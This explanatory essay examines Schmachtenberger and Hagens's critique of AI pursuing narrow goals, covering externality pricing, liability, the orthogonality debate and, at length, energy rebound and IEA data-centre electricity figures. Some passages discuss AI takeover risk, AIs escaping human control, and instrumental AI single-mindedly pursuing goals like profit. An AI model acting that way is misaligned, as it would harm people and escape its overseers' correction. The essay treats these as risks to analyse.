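Prices can lead someone with a narrow goal to take more into account. Suppose one farming method produces a tonne of grain for $200 and does $80 of damage to soil and rivers, while another costs $250 and does $10 of damage. A buyer who cares only about price chooses the first. If a law makes farmers pay for the damage, the prices become $280 and $260, and the same buyer chooses the second, still caring only about price.

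Schmachtenberger points out that a company that voluntarily paid its full costs would price itself out of the market, so a company can pay them only if its competitors must too. This is a good argument for laws. The United States passed one in 1990 to limit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The law required power companies to hold tradable permits for their emissions, and by 2010 emissions had fallen by about two-thirds. Schmachtenberger also says the market as we know it would collapse if everyone had to pay the real cost of everything. He offers no figures for this, and a government can charge for only the worst damage.

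The stronger objection to prices is that somebody has to identify a harm before anyone can charge for it, which brings back the problem of the finite list. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who write contracts, since both have to turn what they want into something others can carry out. No contract covers every possible event, but contracts often work anyway because a court can decide what the parties owe each other when something unexpected happens.

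Liability could do something similar for AI. If developers have to pay for any harm their systems cause, lawmakers don't need to list every harm in advance, and developers have a reason to look for side effects that no regulator has thought of. Schmachtenberger complains that corporations limit the liability of the people who run them, so stronger liability would answer one of his criticisms.

But liability protects only those who can bring a claim. Later generations can't sue, and animals need someone to sue for them. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or leaves no one to compensate. Prices and liability therefore work well for widening goals to include ordinary harm to living people, but much less well for the distant and irreversible harm that worries Schmachtenberger most.

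### Curing disease

Schmachtenberger himself gives the best case against restraint. He says that if his daughter were dying of cancer, he wouldn't want to hear anyone talk about slowing down the systems that might save her. Curing her is a narrow goal by his definition, because it concerns one person, one measure and a short time, but almost any parent would pursue it.

He answers that the same research might make biological weapons much easier to build, and that a cure wouldn't help people who then died in an attack. Whether this justifies a delay depends on how many lives the delay would save and how many it would lose. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, out of a world population of a little over 8 billion. If we assume, very generously, that AI would end those deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would mean 10 million more deaths. If we count only people alive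 today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point.

If AI could prevent every death, about 60 million a year, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone who agrees with Christiano that the chance of a takeover within a year is closer to 10% than to 1% could easily think a year of safety work justified the delay, as long as a takeover would probably kill everyone, but someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could not. The case for delay is stronger if we count future generations, and weaker if we doubt that the extra year would make AI any safer.

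People may also be able to get some of the cures without the danger. With specialised services of the kind Drexler proposes, researchers could keep a model that studies tumours while holding back a system that redesigns itself. This fails if curing the hardest diseases requires the most general AI, and nobody yet knows whether it does. The tumour model could also help someone make a weapon, so it would need its own restrictions. But the value of a cure justifies only the research that the cure requires, and a laboratory that wants to automate all of its own work has to show that the cure requires this automation.

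### Whether a general intelligence would question its goal

So far the argument has assumed that an AI keeps whatever goal people give it or training produces. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon challenge this in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that the conclusion of the usual case for catastrophe doesn't follow, because the case uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass people and escape their control is about general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to consider whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given end.

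The challenge to Schmachtenberger would be that an AI general enough to do all human work could also do philosophy. If told to maximise profit, it might reason about what the profit was for. The most capable systems might then be the least likely to keep pursuing a narrow goal, and his sharp distinction between intelligence and wisdom would start to disappear.

In a 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon, Olle Häggström defended the standard argument. One defense is that being able to question a goal doesn't give an AI a reason to abandon it. A father can wonder why he cares more about his own children than about strangers, understand every argument against it, and still care more about them. An AI needs some standard to evaluate its goal, and if that standard comes from the goal itself, the goal will probably pass. Someone who believes in objective moral truths could answer that a sufficiently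 intelligent mind would discover them. But it would also have to care about them, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral knowledge is enough to motivate anyone.

An intelligence explosion may not need general intelligence in Müller and Cannon's sense either. A laboratory of AI agents could keep improving its models without considering whether the improvement was a good idea. In that case, instrumental intelligence would be enough for both halves of the argument, and "intelligence" would mean the same thing in each.

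Müller and Cannon accept that purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. Schmachtenberger and Hagens emphasise this danger, so the challenge is less of a problem for them than for people who fear a rogue superintelligence. The owners of an AI also might not want it to question its goals. If a social media company's model decided that users ought to log off and sleep, the company could retrain it.

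## Energy, materials and the rebound from efficiency

Energy use is easier to measure than most of the harms that a narrow-boundary goal leaves out. Schmachtenberger and Hagens expect AI to speed up the use of energy and materials even as it makes each use more efficient. A company that aims only to reduce the electricity per AI task can succeed every year while its total electricity use rises, because its goal leaves out how many tasks people run.

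### An economy that needs to grow

Hagens (2020), in *Economics for the future*, argues that the superorganism, his name for the profit-seeking world economy, depends on energy, and therefore on carbon, for its financial surplus. He thinks it has to keep growing partly because of how banks create money. A bank loan creates the sum lent but not the interest, so Hagens concludes that the economy must grow for borrowers to pay what they owe. This doesn't quite follow, because if the bank spends its interest income on wages and dividends, borrowers can earn that money again. Interest alone therefore doesn't make growth necessary, but the pressure to grow is real, because debts are easier to repay in a growing economy and companies and voters want growth for many other reasons.

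Hagens compares AI to the turbo button in a video game because it speeds up everything the superorganism already does. A more efficient economy could in principle use less energy, so he also needs an argument that the savings won't last.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Better engines made power cheaper, so people found many more uses for it. When efficiency saves less energy than expected, economists call the shortfall "rebound". The Jevons paradox is the extreme case, in which total energy use rises.

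Suppose energy is the only cost of some service, such as pumping water. If efficiency η is the amount of service per unit of energy and *p* is the price of energy, the service costs *p*/η. Its price elasticity ε is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. For some constant *A*,

service used = *A* · (*p*/η)^(−ε)

energy used = service used ÷ η = *A* · *p*^(−ε) · η^(ε − 1).

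If the price of energy stays the same, energy use is therefore proportional to η^(ε − 1). The table shows the effect of doubling efficiency, with every quantity starting at 1.

| ε | Service used | Energy used | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 183% |

With ε at 0.5, energy use falls by 29% instead of 50%, so 41% of the expected saving is lost. The paradox occurs only when ε is above 1.

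Energy is rarely the only cost, however. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of an AI task, and a new chip needs half the electricity but costs just as much to buy. The task becomes only 5% cheaper, so energy use falls by 46% even if ε is 1.5. An algorithm that halved both the electricity and the chip time would halve the cost, and at the same ε energy use would rise by 41%. The software gains that self-improving AI would bring are therefore more likely to cause the paradox than most energy-saving equipment is.

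A tax or a cap on energy use could let efficiency save energy even in a growing economy, although Hagens thinks it will do so only after growth ends. If a tax doubles the price of energy when efficiency doubles, the service costs the same as before, so people use the same amount of it and energy use halves. A cap would also prevent a rebound. Voters might still oppose the tax despite the gain in efficiency.

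### The record since 1990

In his conversation with Schmachtenberger, Hagens says that energy efficiency has risen by 36% since 1990 while energy use has risen by 63%. He also says that efficiency improves by about 1.1% a year, which compounds to 36% over 28 years, so both figures probably run to 2018. They are about right for that period, when world energy supply grew by a little over 60% and output per unit of energy rose by at least a third. Energy use has grown since then.

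These figures don't show that efficiency caused the growth in energy use. Together they imply that world output grew 2.2-fold, which would have taken 122% more energy at 1990 efficiency, rather than 63% more. The Jevons paradox holds only if output would have grown by less than 63% without the efficiency gains. World population grew by about 44% over the same years, so output per person would then have risen by less than about 13%, instead of 54%, and efficiency would be responsible for most of the actual rise. That is possible, because cheap power has transformed many industries, but it needs separate evidence.

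CREDS, a British research centre on energy demand, describes a review of 21 studies that modelled how prices, production and spending across a whole economy adjust to an efficiency gain. The average rebound was 58% and the median was 55%. Brockway and Sorrell (2021) report an average of 71% from 12 other studies, and suggest that a large rebound may help explain why energy use and economic output have grown together.

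With a rebound of 58%, doubling efficiency cuts energy use by 21% instead of 50%. This supports Hagens's view that efficiency saves much less than people expect, but not his stronger claim that it increases total energy use. The estimates are uncertain because they come largely from models, and CREDS says such effects are extremely difficult to measure. An average over many kinds of improvement may also be a poor guide to a technology that creates new industries, as the steam engine did and AI might.

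### The electricity that AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used estimates of data centres' electricity use. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, this use rose by 17% in 2025 to 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, which implies about 415 TWh in 2024. The agency projected 950 TWh for 2030 but raised this to 1,000 TWh in its World Energy Outlook in November, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports.

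| Year | Data-centre electricity | Share of world electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 415 TWh | About 1.5% |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | About 1.7% |
| 2030, April projection | 950 TWh | About 2.8% |
| 2030, November projection | 1,000 TWh | About 3.0% |

The shares for 2025 and 2030 are based on the IEA's totals for world electricity use, 28,200 TWh and 33,600 TWh, as reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The table covers all data centres, including those that stream films and store bank records. AI accounts for most of the growth, and electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

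The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold every year. If a simple AI text query replaced every ordinary internet search, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, and people are doing more of both.

This looks like the Jevons paradox. If efficiency rose tenfold, electricity use rose by 50%, and lower prices explained all the extra demand, ε would be about 1.2. That calculation is only suggestive, because AI's greater capability also increased demand, and investors paid for many of the new data centres in the hope of later profits. Without the efficiency gains, some of the new uses would have been too expensive, but nobody can observe how much electricity AI would then have used.

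Shortages also complicate the comparison. A laboratory that can't get more chips will probably keep the ones it has in full use. A better algorithm then lets it do more work with the same electricity, so the rebound is 100%, whatever the elasticity would be if chips were plentiful. Asianet Newsable quotes the IEA as expecting shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment to last for years and to slow the growth of data centres.

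Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports an IEA projection that data-centre emissions will rise by 70% by 2030, more slowly than electricity use, which will roughly double. Natural gas would supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, and coal about half in China.

The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year, several times the extra 100 TWh or so that data centres will need each year. But total demand is forecast to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year, so renewables alone won't quite keep up. The gap could equally be attributed to data centres or to other growing uses, such as air conditioning.

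Evidence on materials is more limited. Hagens worries about copper, cobalt and neodymium, a metal used in powerful magnets. The IEA's *Artificial intelligence* raises concerns about supplies of copper and gallium for data centres. The world's stock of AI servers has grown 18-fold since 2020, so more efficient chips haven't led companies to build fewer machines. We can't infer from this how much extra mining AI causes, since newer servers contain different amounts of each metal and AI might reduce waste in other industries.

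### Emissions saved and caused elsewhere

AI's indirect effects on energy demand could be larger than its own electricity use. AI can help factories waste less heat and grid operators carry more power on existing lines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in the same year.

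We can compare these estimates by converting them into carbon dioxide. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) reports projected energy emissions of 36.2 billion tonnes in 2035. For the last two rows of the table, we assume that the energy saved or added produces emissions at the average rate.

| Effect of AI in 2035 | IEA estimate | Change in CO2, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
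| Electricity for all data centres | About 350 million tonnes of CO2 | +0.35 |
| Savings from known uses of AI | 3% of final energy use | −1.1 |
| Faster economic growth | 1% to 4% more energy demand | +0.4 to +1.4 |

The total ranges from a cut of about 0.4 billion tonnes to an increase of about 0.7 billion. If a 58% rebound reduced the savings, AI would raise emissions at both ends of the range, though this calculation may count some of the extra growth twice. The last row is probably too high, because the IEA expects most of the extra growth in rich countries' service industries, which use relatively little energy.

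The savings also depend on energy companies and their customers using the tools. The IEA's survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the biggest barrier. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* adds that only 10% of the world's electricity use falls under policies that make electricity data openly available. AI's electricity use is already growing, while most of the savings are still only a possibility.

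Some uses of AI could save energy on each task and still increase emissions. The IEA gives the example of people switching from public transport to self-driving cars. Suppose a self-driving car uses 15% less fuel per kilometre, but people travel 30% further by car because they can work or sleep on the way. Fuel use then rises by about 10%. AI can also help companies find and extract oil and gas more cheaply, which makes burning them more attractive.

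### What self-improvement would change

Self-improving AI would probably make efficiency rise faster. Suppose it raises the yearly gain from tenfold to a hundredfold. The earlier formula then gives the following values for AI's energy use after a year, relative to 1 at the start.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| 100 times | 0.40 | 2.51 |

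Faster progress makes the change larger but doesn't reverse its direction, which depends on ε. The data from 2025 indicate the value of ε only roughly. A more capable AI might also find uses that nobody would pay for today at any price, which would raise demand beyond what the formula predicts.

An intelligence explosion that used only existing chips couldn't directly consume much more electricity. Mint puts the world's data-centre capacity at 120 gigawatts. Running all of it at full power for a year would take about 1,050 TWh, or 3.7% of the electricity the world used in 2025. To use far more, companies would have to build more data centres and power stations.

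The effect of faster economic growth could be much larger. If world output grew by 30% a year for a decade, it would rise almost 14-fold. Even if the energy needed for each unit of output fell by 10% a year, total energy use would rise almost fivefold. Mines and power stations might not expand fast enough, in which case energy would limit growth. The IEA's estimate of 1% to 4% doesn't cover this possibility, because it assumes AI makes people somewhat more productive at particular tasks. Hagens's concern is therefore much more serious if AI can do all human work than if it remains an assistant.

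AI might also speed up the development of clean energy. The IEA notes that new energy technologies often take decades to develop, and that AI suits many of the problems involved, such as searching huge numbers of possible designs. There is little evidence yet of how much time this could save. Only 2% of the equity raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies whose business involves AI. A better solar panel would also still need factories, land and grid connections.

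Energy policy already measurably affects emissions. According to Hindustan Times, the IEA projects that if governments carry out the policies they have announced, electricity generation will rise by 36% between 2025 and 2035 while emissions from power stations fall by 15%. Energy use can therefore grow without carbon emissions growing, contrary to what Hagens's account of the superorganism suggests. But solar output would rise by about 6,700 TWh over the decade while coal output would fall by only about 1,800 TWh, so most of the new solar power would meet new demand instead of replacing coal. If AI made solar panels much cheaper, people would have more energy, but the fall in coal use would still depend partly on how much governments charged for burning coal.
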